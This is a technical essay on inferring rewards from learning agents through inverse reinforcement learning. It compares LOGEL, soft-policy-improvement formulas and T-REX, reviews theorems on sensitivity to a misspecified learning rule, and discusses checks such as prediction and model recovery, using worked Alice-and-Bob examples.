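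Neither method assumed the right learning rule on the simulated robots. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* notes that PPO violates LOGEL's assumption. The observers saw updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy, and the new agents started from the learner's initial policy rather than its last one. Ramponi and colleagues also included T-REX, which needs only a ranking of the learner's runs and fits a reward under which higher-ranked runs receive more reward. They ranked the runs by time, so T-REX assumed that the learner kept improving but made no assumption about how it learned.

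| Method | What it assumes about learning | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | The policy follows the gradient of the return | Worked, but the new agent learned slowly | Worked |
| Jacq and colleagues' formula | Soft policy improvements | Worked better than LOGEL | Failed |
| T-REX | Later runs are better | Failed | Worked |
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | Stayed at the copied policy | Stayed at the copied policy |

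Another group's experiment reproduced the formula's success on Reacher without the copied starting policy, which is good evidence in the formula's favour. It also reproduced the formula's failure on Hopper. No method did best on both tasks, and the method with the weakest assumption about learning did not do best overall. With two tasks and ten runs of each, it is hard to say which kinds of task suit which method.

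### What a high return can hide

One result on Hopper casts doubt on return as a measure of how accurate an inferred reward is. Around the middle of training, the agent that learned from LOGEL's reward did better than the learner, which had the true reward. Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* found this puzzling, and one said it made them worry about the validity of the results. Ramponi and colleagues replied that the best reward for learning a task can differ from the true one.

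That answer is reasonable, because a reward can make a task easier to learn without changing its best policy. But then the score partly measures how easy a reward is to train on. Since an inferred reward can score better than the true one, the score does not measure closeness to the true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define separate errors for failing to match the learner's policy and for distance from the true reward.

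The reviewers also objected that LOGEL had better features for modelling the reward. On Hopper, it combined features such as the distance the robot had just moved and the squared size of its action, which are close to the terms in the real reward. With Jacq and colleagues' formula, the observer had to fit a neural network instead. One reviewer thought this could easily explain the difference on Hopper, and another suggested giving all the methods the same features. Ramponi and colleagues replied that the network also had an advantage, because it had the same structure as the learner's policy. They also found that LOGEL still worked on Hopper without a helpful feature that marks whether the robot is still upright. The published comparison does not give every method the same features, so it cannot separate the effect of a better learning model from that of a better reward model.

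The most direct look at inferred weights under a wrong rule is a small driving test in the appendix to the LOGEL paper. A simulated car has to join a busier road at a crossing. It follows a set of hand-written rules with adjustable parameters, and the learner improved those parameters by trying out random variations of them. Such a policy has no gradient of the kind LOGEL uses, so the observer approximated it with a simple linear policy. After ten updates, LOGEL inferred these weights, which Ramponi and colleagues describe as quite similar to the real ones:

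| What the learner tries to avoid | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision step that passes | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerky driving | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crashing | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The inferred weights are in the right order, and the distance between the two columns is only 0.07, but the trade-offs are far off. Ignoring jerk and discounting, an agent with the true weights would accept a risky manoeuvre that saves ten decision steps if the chance of a crash were below about 1.7%. An agent with the inferred weights would accept it up to about 43%. The table comes from what Ramponi and colleagues call a preliminary experiment, and the true weights are so lopsided that small errors matter a great deal. It still shows that rewards a small distance apart can lead to dangerously different behaviour, just as a high return is possible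 when the distance is large.

A high return may also depend on which agent does the retraining. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) studied rewards learned from preferences between behaviours, rather than from an agent's learning. In both small discrete tasks and continuous control, the agent trained while the reward was being learned could behave well, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward could fail. Jacq and colleagues' robot scores come from agents that started as copies of the learner, so they do not rule out this failure.

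### Whether simpler methods would do as well

Because a learner eventually becomes something like an expert, an observer could discard the early data and apply ordinary IRL to the rest, or copy the last policy. One reviewer of the LOGEL paper was not convinced that watching only the early stages was better than using the high-scoring runs near the end. Another raised their score after reading the reply, but did not raise it further because they thought IRL or cloning on late data might be a "very strong baseline".

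Ramponi and colleagues replied that an observer need not discard the late runs and sometimes has to act before the learner becomes an expert, for instance when several agents are competing. They also reported an extra grid-world test in which an IRL method for experts failed on the learner's runs. That method assumes that no small change in the policy can raise the return, which is false for a learner. The test shows that observers shouldn't treat a learner as an expert, which the reviewers had not disputed, but it doesn't show what happens if the observer waits until the learner has nearly finished.

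Results from Giles and Chan suggest that it helps to wait until an agent has learned more before inferring its rewards. Their observer that treated a Q-learner as an expert did worst on the earliest runs, and runs became more useful as the learner approached its final policy. The early runs still spoiled the overall result, probably because they counted as much as the later ones. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice in IRL experiments of letting people practise a task before recording them.

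Data from late in learning has its own drawback, since an expert's behaviour reveals less about the actions it avoids. A fair test would give every method the same record and score the inferred reward in the original environment and in a changed one. One reviewer asked for something similar, with several rewards in the same environment. Neither Jacq and colleagues nor Ramponi and colleagues ran such a test on the robots.

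### Changing the rule on purpose

Giles and Chan did vary the learning rule deliberately and scored the inferred reward itself. Their learners updated each value estimate towards a target,

y = r + γ(λy′ + (1−λ)V̂(s′)),

where y′ is the target for the next step and V̂(s′) is the learner's current estimate of the next state's value. With λ = 0 this is Q-learning, and with λ = 1 it is direct evaluation. Giles and Chan tried many combinations of the learner's λ and the λ that the observer assumed, with 150 experiments for each form of misspecification.

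Assuming the wrong λ did limited damage. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. When the true and assumed values were furthest apart, the observer did about as poorly as when it treated the learner as an expert. Every combination of true and assumed λ did better than the starting probability of 4%.

This is a cleaner test than a retrained agent's return, though a probability of 20% on the true reward still leaves 80% on wrong ones, and the score does not measure how wrong those are. The rest of the assumed learning rule was also correct. The observer knew that the learner started with all its estimates at zero, how its learning rate fell with experience, and that it chose by softmax with β = 2. In Jacq and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the whole form of the update could be wrong.

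Later methods have mostly been tested on learners that follow the assumed learning rule. Caliskan and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that made soft policy improvements. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, by Sivakumar and colleagues, the learner always used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, as the observer assumed. They did test observers that assumed the wrong size for the learner's neural network, which had two layers and 16 hidden units. When the observer assumed 8 or 24 units, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 57.9, about the same as the learner's 57.5. When it assumed 32 units, the agent scored 46.9. The agent scored 52.2 when the observer assumed three layers and 54.9 when it assumed five, so a network less like the learner's did not always do worse.

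Their experiment also shows how return can hide uncertainty about the reward. When they trained the reward network ten times, the inferred rewards varied most in squares that the learner had seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner. Those squares lie off the best path and hardly affect the return. No published test since 2020 seems to have repeated the comparison across several learning algorithms, whether using return or a better measure.

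The learners in all these experiments are programs. One of the LOGEL paper's reviewers asked for data from people, or at least from a realistic simulation of how people learn. Ramponi and colleagues pointed to the driving test, and the reviewer replied that it was not quite what they had been looking for. Giles and Chan also call for experiments with people and for a check on whether their learning model fits people. Such experiments may still be possible even though people's true rewards are unknown. An experimenter who pays people for their choices, as Huys and colleagues did, knows at least which outcomes pay more, and could check whether an observer that sees only the choices ranks the outcomes correctly.

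## Does a nearly correct learning rule give a nearly correct reward?

A nearly correct learning rule sometimes gives a nearly correct reward, depending on the error. If an observer is slightly wrong about a learner's temperature, the inferred reward is slightly too large or too small, which rarely matters. But if the observer is slightly wrong about how far ahead the learner looks, or overlooks a small habit, the inferred reward can rank things in the wrong order. Experiments that swap one whole algorithm for another can't show which small errors matter. Theory can, though most of it concerns agents that have finished learning.

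### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) represents the observer's assumptions as a function f from rewards to policies. The agent follows a different function g. The observer sees the policy g(r), where r is the agent's true reward, and infers a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). For f to be robust to g, every r̂ that the observer could infer must be equivalent to r. Robustness also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the inferred reward is equivalent to r when the agent does follow f.

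"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, shaping, and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

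They also prove that f is robust to g exactly when, for every reward r, g(r) = f(r′) for some r′ equivalent to r. The agent may therefore deviate from the observer's model only by behaving as the model predicts an agent with an equivalent reward would. Few deviations meet this condition, as the results for the three usual models of an expert show.

| The observer assumes that the agent | Errors that keep the order of all policies right | Errors that keep the best policies right |
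|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Chooses by a softmax of the best policy's values | A wrong temperature | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |

The right-hand entry for the softmax model covers a wide range of experts, but it excludes a learner like Alice if she still favours a bad move in even one position. An observer who treats her as a softmax expert therefore has this guarantee only once her favourite move is the best one in every position.

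None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a reward with similar best policies, but left the question open. Their next paper showed that this is not guaranteed.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

To study small errors, we need a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distance can be large between r and 1,000r, which order all policies alike, and small between 0.001r and −0.001r, which order them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, first remove shaping and redistribution by choosing, from all the rewards that differ only in those ways, the one with the smallest sum of squares. They then scale each result to length 1 and take half the distance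 between the two. This measure is 0 if the rewards order all policies alike, 1 if they order them in opposite ways, and about 0.71 for most unrelated pairs, which are almost at right angles and so about √2 apart before halving. The most return an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward lies between two positive constant multiples of this distance. The reward that Bob inferred for Alice's corner, edge and centre openings is 0.84 from hers by this measure, although both rank the corner first.

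Skalse and Abate prove that if reward shaping doesn't change a model's policies, then any error in its discount factor, however small, means there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state.

For example, suppose an agent can travel to its goal directly or by way of a stop. Bob assumes γ̂ = 0.90, the agent uses 0.91, and Bob has found a reward that fits the agent's behaviour and makes the detour worth 1 more than the direct route. He could also add 900 to the reward for entering the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At his discount factor the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the new reward fits equally well. At the agent's discount factor they add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, so the detour is worth 9 less than the direct route.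 A closer guess than 0.90 would not remove the problem, because Bob could add and subtract larger amounts.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar failure. Suppose an agent on a grid steps right and lands with equal probability on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of its diagonal neighbours, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 1 on average for stepping right, so a slipping agent behaves identically under them. If the observer thinks the agent never slips, going right looks best under the first reward and going left looks best under the second. No such pair exists if the reward depends only on the state and the action,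 as in Alice's game. However, the shaping term −γE[g(s′)] still contains the transition probabilities, so an error in them can cause the same problem as an error in γ.

A third theorem shows that if a model's policies change smoothly with the reward, no bound on the policy error, however tight, guarantees a distance below 1. For example, with β = 1, an agent that values A above B by 0.02 chooses A 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, since a large shaping term can make a reward large while the preference stays tiny.

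These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards makes a model fail the definition, even if the observer would do well with nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest ruling out unlikely rewards in advance, which works only if the true reward isn't ruled out too. They still conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification, and that people who use it to learn preferences should check the inferred rewards carefully.

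### From one policy to a sequence of policies

These theorems about standard models treat the observation as a single fixed policy, but a learner produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, one after another. The definitions in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper cover this case because they let f map a reward to any kind of object, including such a sequence. The condition for robustness then applies to the whole sequence, so a learner may differ from the assumed learning rule only if every policy in its sequence is the one the assumed rule would have produced under an equivalent reward.

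A constant error in the temperature passes this test for soft policy improvement, and a constant error in η passes it for the plain policy gradient, because each only rescales the inferred reward. A constant error in η fails the test for a Q-learner, because the Q-learner's estimates approach the reward along a curve whose shape depends on η, and no change to the reward can make up for a wrong η.

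The discount result also carries over from a single policy to a sequence of policies. If rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same sequence, Bob can add a huge shaping term to his inferred reward, or subtract it, without changing the fit. At another discount factor, the two versions are nearly opposite, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the true reward must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. This argument covers soft policy improvement, because shaping doesn't change its updates, and exact policy gradients, because shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. It doesn't cover a learner like Giles and Chan's, whose starting estimates of zero let an observer identify the shaping.

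The formula of Jacq and colleagues returns one particular reward out of all those that fit, and its error from a wrong γ is proportional to γ̂ − γ. If γ̂ is close to γ, that reward is nearly right when judged at the learner's own discount factor. But the inferred reward can be badly wrong if an observer treats the shaped versions as interchangeable and picks one for another reason, such as being easier to represent with a neural network.

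More data from the same learner doesn't necessarily help. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model isn't robust to some error, nothing computed from it is either, as long as the model can explain the agent's behavior. So an observer who goes wrong even when it sees the learner's exact policy at every step also has no guarantee when it sees only the last one. The condition that the model can explain the behavior matters more for sequences than for single policies, because a wrong rule may be unable to reproduce a long sequence under any reward. Most practical observers then report the reward that fits best, and the theory doesn't cover how good that reward is.

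### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their observer picks the reward parameters that make the data most likely. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

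Hong and colleagues' first theorem is as pessimistic as those of Skalse and Abate. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions, there is an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Their example has one unknown parameter θ between 0 and 1, where a high θ rewards actions near 1 and a low θ rewards actions near 0. The observer sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is almost 0, but when θ is below 0.001 this agent greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that overvaluing it barely affects the divergence between the agent's policy and the model. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the agent's error has to fall exactly where the observed actions are.

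Their second theorem needs two assumptions. Only one set of parameters may fit the data best, and the log-probability of every action must be strongly concave in the parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least some constant c > 0 everywhere. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average divergence is over the states that the agent visits. For small errors the divergence itself grows with the square of the change in probabilities, so the reward error grows roughly in proportion to the model's error.

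The factor 2/c can be large. In a softmax choice between two actions with β = 1, the curvature is p(1−p), where p is the probability of the first action. If p is 0.5, the curvature is 0.25 and 2/c is 8. If the candidate rewards include some for which p is 0.99, c is at most 0.0099 and 2/c is at least 200. Concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

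For an agent with a slightly different discount factor, they bound the divergence by a multiple of |γ̂ − γ|. This looks like the opposite of what Skalse and Abate proved, but the first assumption explains the difference. If only one reward fits best, there are no shaped versions to choose from. Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward is rare in practice, that ordinary distance between parameters can mislead, and that nobody knows when strong concavity holds. The bound is also loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 8.9, as large as that of a model that gave the agent's usual action a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

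Hong and colleagues then tested whether small model errors led to small reward errors. In three grid worlds, an agent could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a riskier path to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. The agent either overestimated its control over its movements or had too low a discount factor. In a game where a player lands a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. In every test, the reward error grew smoothly with the divergence.

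One of those tests used agents that were still learning. Hong and colleagues stopped training a lander at various points and had the observer assume it was nearly optimal. Both errors grew gradually as the amount of training fell. The observer saw only a fixed policy from one stage of training, so the test shows the effect of mistaking a learner for an expert. It provides little evidence about inferring rewards from the changes between stages.

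For the last test they collected runs from 10 people, who tended to crash before they had moved the craft far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then gave the observer mixtures of this policy and the nearly optimal one as its model of the human. The reward error shrank steadily as the imitated policy's share of the mixture grew. The design guarantees an improvement once the model is entirely the imitated policy, so the useful finding is the steady decline before that point.

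In all these experiments, the observer had to infer only one unknown number in the reward, and that number lay within a fixed range. The inferred reward therefore could not include shaping, and the observer's estimate could never be off by more than the width of the range. The experiments are good evidence for cases where the observer knows nearly everything about the form of the reward.

### Why a wrong temperature costs so little

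The most favourable result concerns the temperature. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. The observer trains a new agent on the inferred reward and scores that agent by the true reward plus the same bonus.

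If the expert's inverse temperature is β and the observer assumes β̂, the expert behaves exactly like one that has inverse temperature β̂ and a reward β/β̂ times as large. Villin and colleagues prove that this costs at most

(β/β̂ − 1)² × K,

where K measures how strongly the expert's policy responds to a change in the size of its reward. The cost has no first-order term because the right policy is already at the top of its value, and near a maximum small steps in any direction lose very little. Take one choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, with β̂ = 1. If the true β is 1.1, the loss is about 0.001, and if it is 1.2, the loss is about 0.004.

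The loss arises only because the new agent also chooses partly at random. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies, so an agent that maximised the inferred reward would lose nothing.

The proof requires the mismatch to be small, and very small for long tasks. With β̂ = 1, ten steps, feature values of at most 1 and a fully identifiable reward vector of length 1, the two temperatures must differ by less than 1%. This is probably a limitation of the proof, since a larger temperature error still only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues also point out that the error from the mismatch never disappears. More demonstrations reduce the error from limited data, but the observer keeps learning the rescaled reward.

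### How watching a learner magnifies small errors

A learner's updates respond strongly to some parts of its reward and weakly to others, and an observer has to divide by that response. Suppose the observer infers reward weights by least squares, and the learner's true update is

Δ = ηGω + u.

As before, G records how strongly each policy parameter responds to each feature of the reward, and ω holds the true weights. The new term u is whatever the assumed rule leaves out, such as a habit or some curiosity. Putting this update into the least-squares formula gives

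ω̂ − ω = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀu / η.

If each feature has its own parameter, the error in a weight is the unexplained part of that parameter's change, divided by the product of η and the response.

Suppose Alice's true weights are 1 for captures and 2 for corners, with η = 1. Her updates respond to captures with a strength of 1 and to corners with a strength of only 0.05, perhaps because she rarely gets near a corner. The assumed rule predicts changes of 1 and 0.1. A small habit that the rule doesn't include adds 0.1 to each, so Bob sees 1.1 and 0.2 and infers weights of 1.1 and 4. The habit causes an error of 0.1 in the capture weight and 2 in the corner weight. If it had instead lowered the second change by 0.1, he would have concluded that she didn't care about corners.

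Features that overlap heavily have the same effect, even if Alice responds strongly to each. If nearly every move that takes a corner also captures a piece, we can estimate the sum of the two weights accurately from her updates, but their difference only very poorly.

Watching more updates helps only if u varies at random around zero. If a habit pushes every update the same way, Bob's error is the same after a thousand updates as after one. A penalty on large weights limits the error but introduces another. With λ = 0.01, the inferred weights become 1.09 and 0.8. The error in the second weight falls from 2 to 1.2, but Bob now thinks that Alice prefers captures.

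Hong and colleagues' bound contains the same magnification. After one gradient step on a softmax policy, its constant c is proportional to the square of the weakest response. Lowering that response from 1 to 0.05 makes c 400 times smaller, so the bound allows a squared error 400 times larger, or an error 20 times larger.

The wrong weights may not harm the new agent as long as it stays in the learner's environment. There, they cause an error of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 in one parameter and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 in the other. The large error in the second weight does no more harm than the small one in the first, because corners hardly matter there. If Bob moves the agent to a board where corners matter as much as captures, the error in the second parameter grows to 1 × 2 = 2. Villin and colleagues find the same pattern in experts. The parts of the reward to which an expert's policy is most sensitive need the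 fewest demonstrations, and those to which it is insensitive can't be learned in that environment at all. Their remedy is to have the expert demonstrate in environments that reveal the missing parts, but a person who watches somebody learn can seldom arrange that.

The formula for soft policy improvement is less fragile. If a learner keeps a share 1 − w of its old policy, its new policy differs from the one the formula assumes by an amount proportional to 1 − w. In the earlier example, where the learner initially chose the better action 10% of the time, keeping 5% of the old policy gives an inferred gap of 0.84 after one update, against a true gap of 1. But the formula uses the logarithms of the action probabilities, so the observer has to estimate those logarithms accurately. If a learner takes an action once in 1,000 times and the observer estimates twice, the inferred reward for that action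 rises by 0.69 at τ = 1. Rare actions are another case of a weak response, since a large change in their reward barely changes how often the learner takes them.

### Mild and serious errors

| What the observer has slightly wrong | How serious | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A constant temperature, for soft policy improvement | Mild | A rescaled reward gives the same policies |
| A constant η, for a plain gradient learner | Mild | A rescaled reward gives the same policies |
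| A constant η, for a Q-learner that starts at zero | Mild | Each inferred reward is off by a factor between η/η̂ and 1 |
| The size of a UCB learner's bonus for uncertainty | Mild | All the inferred gaps change by the same factor |
| The share of its old policy that a learner keeps, when the observer uses the soft-improvement formula | Mild, unless some old probabilities were tiny | The error is proportional to the share and to the logarithms of the old probabilities |
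| Random disturbances in the updates | Mild over many updates | They average out |
| An η that drifts over time | Mild if features are separate, serious if they overlap | Separate weights change by no more than the rates do, but overlap magnifies the difference |
| The discount factor or the transition probabilities | Mild if known features or starting estimates fix the shaping, otherwise without limit | Shaping that cancels under the observer's assumptions doesn't cancel for the learner |
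| A small push in the same direction at every update | Serious for features with a weak response | The observer divides the push by the response, and more data doesn't remove it |

A bonus for randomness can make an otherwise harmless error in the learning rate η harmful. Doubling a plain gradient learner's reward and halving η normally leaves its updates unchanged, but if the learner also gets the bonus, the updates change because halving η halves the bonus's effect too. An observer who has η wrong can then compensate only by rescaling both the reward and the temperature by the same factor.

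## How can an observer tell that its assumed learning rule is wrong?

An observer can catch many wrong learning rules without knowing the true reward, because a wrong rule tends to produce inferred rewards that conflict with one another or with what the learner does next. The easiest check is to infer the reward separately from each update and compare the results. A stricter check is to predict an update that the observer hasn't used yet. The most laborious is to simulate learners with known rewards and see whether the inference recovers those rewards, though a wrong rule can pass all three checks.

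### Comparing the rewards from separate updates

If Alice wants the same things throughout and Bob has her learning rule right, he should infer the same reward from every update, apart from noise and whatever the rule can't determine. For a learner that makes soft policy improvements, the undetermined part is shaping. The formula of Jacq and colleagues gives one reward per update, each with its own shaping term, so Bob has to check whether the difference between two rewards is itself a shaping term, rather than whether it is zero. In a game with 25 positions and four moves in each, a reward is a list of 100 numbers. If γ is below 1, shaping can account for 25 dimensions of the difference between two such lists, which leaves 75 dimensions in which the rewards from two updates can differ if Bob's rule is wrong.

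Jacq and colleagues' algorithm already carries out most of this check when it looks for the single reward that best fits all the updates. They use the fit only to find the reward, but the remaining mismatch also measures how badly the updates disagree. There will be some mismatch even under the right rule, because Bob's estimates of Alice's policies are noisy. However, a wrong rule often makes the inferred reward drift in one direction, while noise scatters it in both.

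In the earlier example of a learner that keeps part of its old policy, the inferred gap between A and B rose by 0.5 at every update, from −1.70 to 0.30 over five updates. If Bob estimates each policy from only 20 choices, the first and fifth gaps differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so he would probably notice the change. For neighbouring updates to differ by two standard errors, he would need about 200 choices after each one, so it is better to compare updates that are far apart.

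A wrong discount factor also causes drift, but only until the learner's policy settles, and some serious errors cause no drift. The small habit that made Bob overrate corners in an earlier example causes none if Alice's updates respond to captures and corners in the same way each time, because he then gets the same wrong weights each time. Bob also can't compare updates that have nothing in common. If one involves only captures and the next only corners, he can infer only one of the two weights from each.

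An observer also can't reliably tell from drift what is wrong with the assumed learning rule. In the earlier table, a partial updater with a bonus for randomness and a Q-learner gave the same sequence of inferred gaps, although their update rules are different.

The assumed rule may be right and the reward changing. Alice might begin by wanting to please her grandfather and end by wanting to beat him. In the two-action example, a learner that made perfect soft policy improvements while its true gap changed from −1.70 to −1.20 and so on would go through the same policies as the partial updater, whose gap is always 1. Many other pairs of rule and reward fit equally well. Observing a second learner with the same reward and a different starting policy would help, though Bob seldom knows that two people want the same thing. It would help because the drift in the partial updater's inferred reward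 depends on where it started, while a change in the true reward need not.

### Predicting the next policy

Bob can test his assumed learning rule by predicting Alice's next policy. He infers a reward from the updates he has seen, works out what each move is worth under that reward if she keeps playing as she does now, and applies the assumed rule. When she next changes her play, he compares her new policy with his prediction. He has to leave the tested update out of the inference, because the formula can reproduce any single update perfectly.

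Caliskan and colleagues suggest this check for agents that learn side by side and infer each other's rewards as they go. An agent can take good predictions as evidence that its current estimates are sound. For learners that make soft policy improvements and whose rewards stay fixed, they prove bounds in both directions between prediction error and reward error. One is the bound given earlier. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, predicting every log-probability to within 0.1 puts the inferred reward within 0.19 of the true one, up to shaping.

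Under the other bound, if the inferred reward is close to the true one, up to shaping, then the predicted policy is close to the actual one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. So a bad prediction means that Bob has the reward wrong, the rule wrong, or a poor estimate of Alice's current policy. A good prediction is weaker evidence, because both bounds assume that the rule is correct.

It is weaker still if Bob measures accuracy only by the divergence. Caliskan and colleagues give a version of the first bound for that case, but its multiplier grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With five actions, τ = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 100,000.

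With the partial updater, Bob predicts the learner's next policy well even though he has its preference backwards. After the first update, he infers a gap of −1.70 and predicts that the learner will next choose A 15% of the time. It chooses A 23% of the time, so the divergence between the predicted and actual policies is only 0.02. With one state, his prediction is the policy he has just seen, so it is more accurate when the learner changes more slowly. If η were 0.05 instead of 0.5, he would be wrong by half a percentage point.

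Bob should therefore check that his predictions are better than a prediction of no change, and he should predict further ahead. If he runs the assumed rule forward from the first update, without correcting it against the learner's later choices, he predicts that the learner will still choose A 15% of the time after 20 updates. By then, the learner actually chooses A more than 99.9% of the time.

Psychologists have a similar problem when they fit learning models to people's choices, because a model can predict choices well without explaining them. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare this to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often right but explains nothing about the weather. They simulated a noisy Q-learner choosing between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the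 other 20%, with the probabilities swapped after 15 trials. A model that only repeats the previous choice predicted the learner's choices better than a win-stay, lose-shift model did. But when the repetition model made its own choices, it couldn't follow the swap because it ignores rewards. Palminteri and colleagues recommend simulating every candidate model and rejecting those that can't reproduce the behaviour of interest. In their survey of modelling studies in leading journals, up to 82% did not include such simulations.

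Caliskan and colleagues' experiments measured how well the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones, not how well they predicted the next policy. It is therefore unknown how often the check would catch a wrong rule in practice.

### Simulating learners and trying to recover their rewards

Bob can find out how his method behaves under a wrong rule by simulating learners. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the standard procedure for psychologists. In parameter recovery, the analyst simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the same model to them, and compares the fitted values with the true ones. In model recovery, the analyst simulates choices from every candidate model, fits every candidate to each set of choices, and counts how often the true model fits best. Psychologists usually know the rewards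 because they pay them out, but Bob doesn't, so he has to vary the reward as well as the rule in his simulations.

The table shows the smallest useful case, in which a learner starts by choosing A 10% of the time and makes five updates. It uses either soft policy improvement or the partial update without a bonus for randomness (η = 0.5). It truly prefers either A or B by 1. Each observer knows τ = 1 and the learner's exact policies, and reports the average gap over the five updates.

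| Learner's true rule | True gap (A minus B) | Gap inferred by assuming soft policy improvement | Gap inferred by assuming the partial update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 1 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Soft policy improvement | −1 | −1.00 | 0.48 |
| Partial update | 1 | −0.70 | 1.00 |
| Partial update | −1 | −3.70 | −1.00 |

Both observers recover the reward when they assume the right learning rule, and each gets the reward's sign wrong in one of the two cases where it assumes the wrong rule. The observer that assumes soft policy improvement infers a preference for A in only one row of the table, where it is right. It infers a preference for B in the other three rows and is wrong in one of them. If the four rows are equally likely beforehand, this observer is certain to be right when it infers a preference for A and has a two-in-three chance of being right when it infers a preference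 for B.

A recovery table shows how often each model best fits the data simulated from each model. Wilson and Collins recommend using it to calculate the probability that the best-fitting model produced the data. They simulated five models of choice between two options, 100 times each, and assumed that all five were equally likely beforehand. A model that combined learning from rewards with a habit of repeating choices was the best fit to only 30% of the data sets it generated, but when it did fit best, there was a 97% chance that it had produced the data. A model of random responding was always the best fit to its own data, but when it fit best, there was only a 54% chance that it had produced the data.

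The results depend on which learners the analyst simulates. If the learner in the table had started by choosing A and B equally often, both observers would have got every sign right, and Bob would have concluded that the choice of rule hardly matters. Wilson and Collins advise simulating over the range of parameter values that the real data suggest. In their test, the learning rate was harder to recover when the inverse temperature β was below 1 or above 10. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which estimates of the learning rate were far off for most true rates above 0.5. Above that level, the average estimate was roughly the same for all true rates and depended mainly on how noisy the simulated choices were.

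When data are simulated from a known model, model comparison often identifies that model, but seldom every time. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, the comparison picked the true model for 104 of 120 datasets simulated from one model and 101 of 120 from another. In simulations by Sugawara and Katahira, the true model came out best in nine of ten cases. Rules are harder to tell apart when one contains another. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), the fullest model included all the update rules of two simpler ones, and the comparison often attributed data simulated from the fullest model to one of those two.

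Work on inferring rewards from learners includes only parts of such a test. Jacq and colleagues' observer had only one assumed rule, and Giles and Chan varied only λ. Caliskan and colleagues used one rule and two reward functions. The inferred rewards correlated at 0.55 and 0.47 with the true rewards that matched them, and at 0.40 and 0.32 with those that didn't. The method can tell the two apart, but a correlation of 0.4 with the wrong reward means that a positive correlation is not much of a success. (Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two functions are very similar.)

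Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case, because the mind is likely to be more complex than any of the models being compared. A comparison can only pick the best of the rules the analyst thought of, so if Alice learns in some other way, Bob's comparison cannot identify her rule.

### When a flexible rule fits the data

Bob might try to avoid this by assuming a very flexible rule, such as a neural network that can imitate many kinds of learner. It would probably predict Alice well, but that wouldn't show that it responds to rewards as she does.

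Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated learners that chose among four options with drifting payoffs. In one version, the learners relied only on what they had learned from rewards, apart from some random choices. A language model fine-tuned on their past choices and rewards gave their next choices a typical probability (geometric mean) of 68%, close to the true rule's 70%. A separately trained copy that saw no rewards still reached 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. Past choices carry a lot of information because they result from past rewards.

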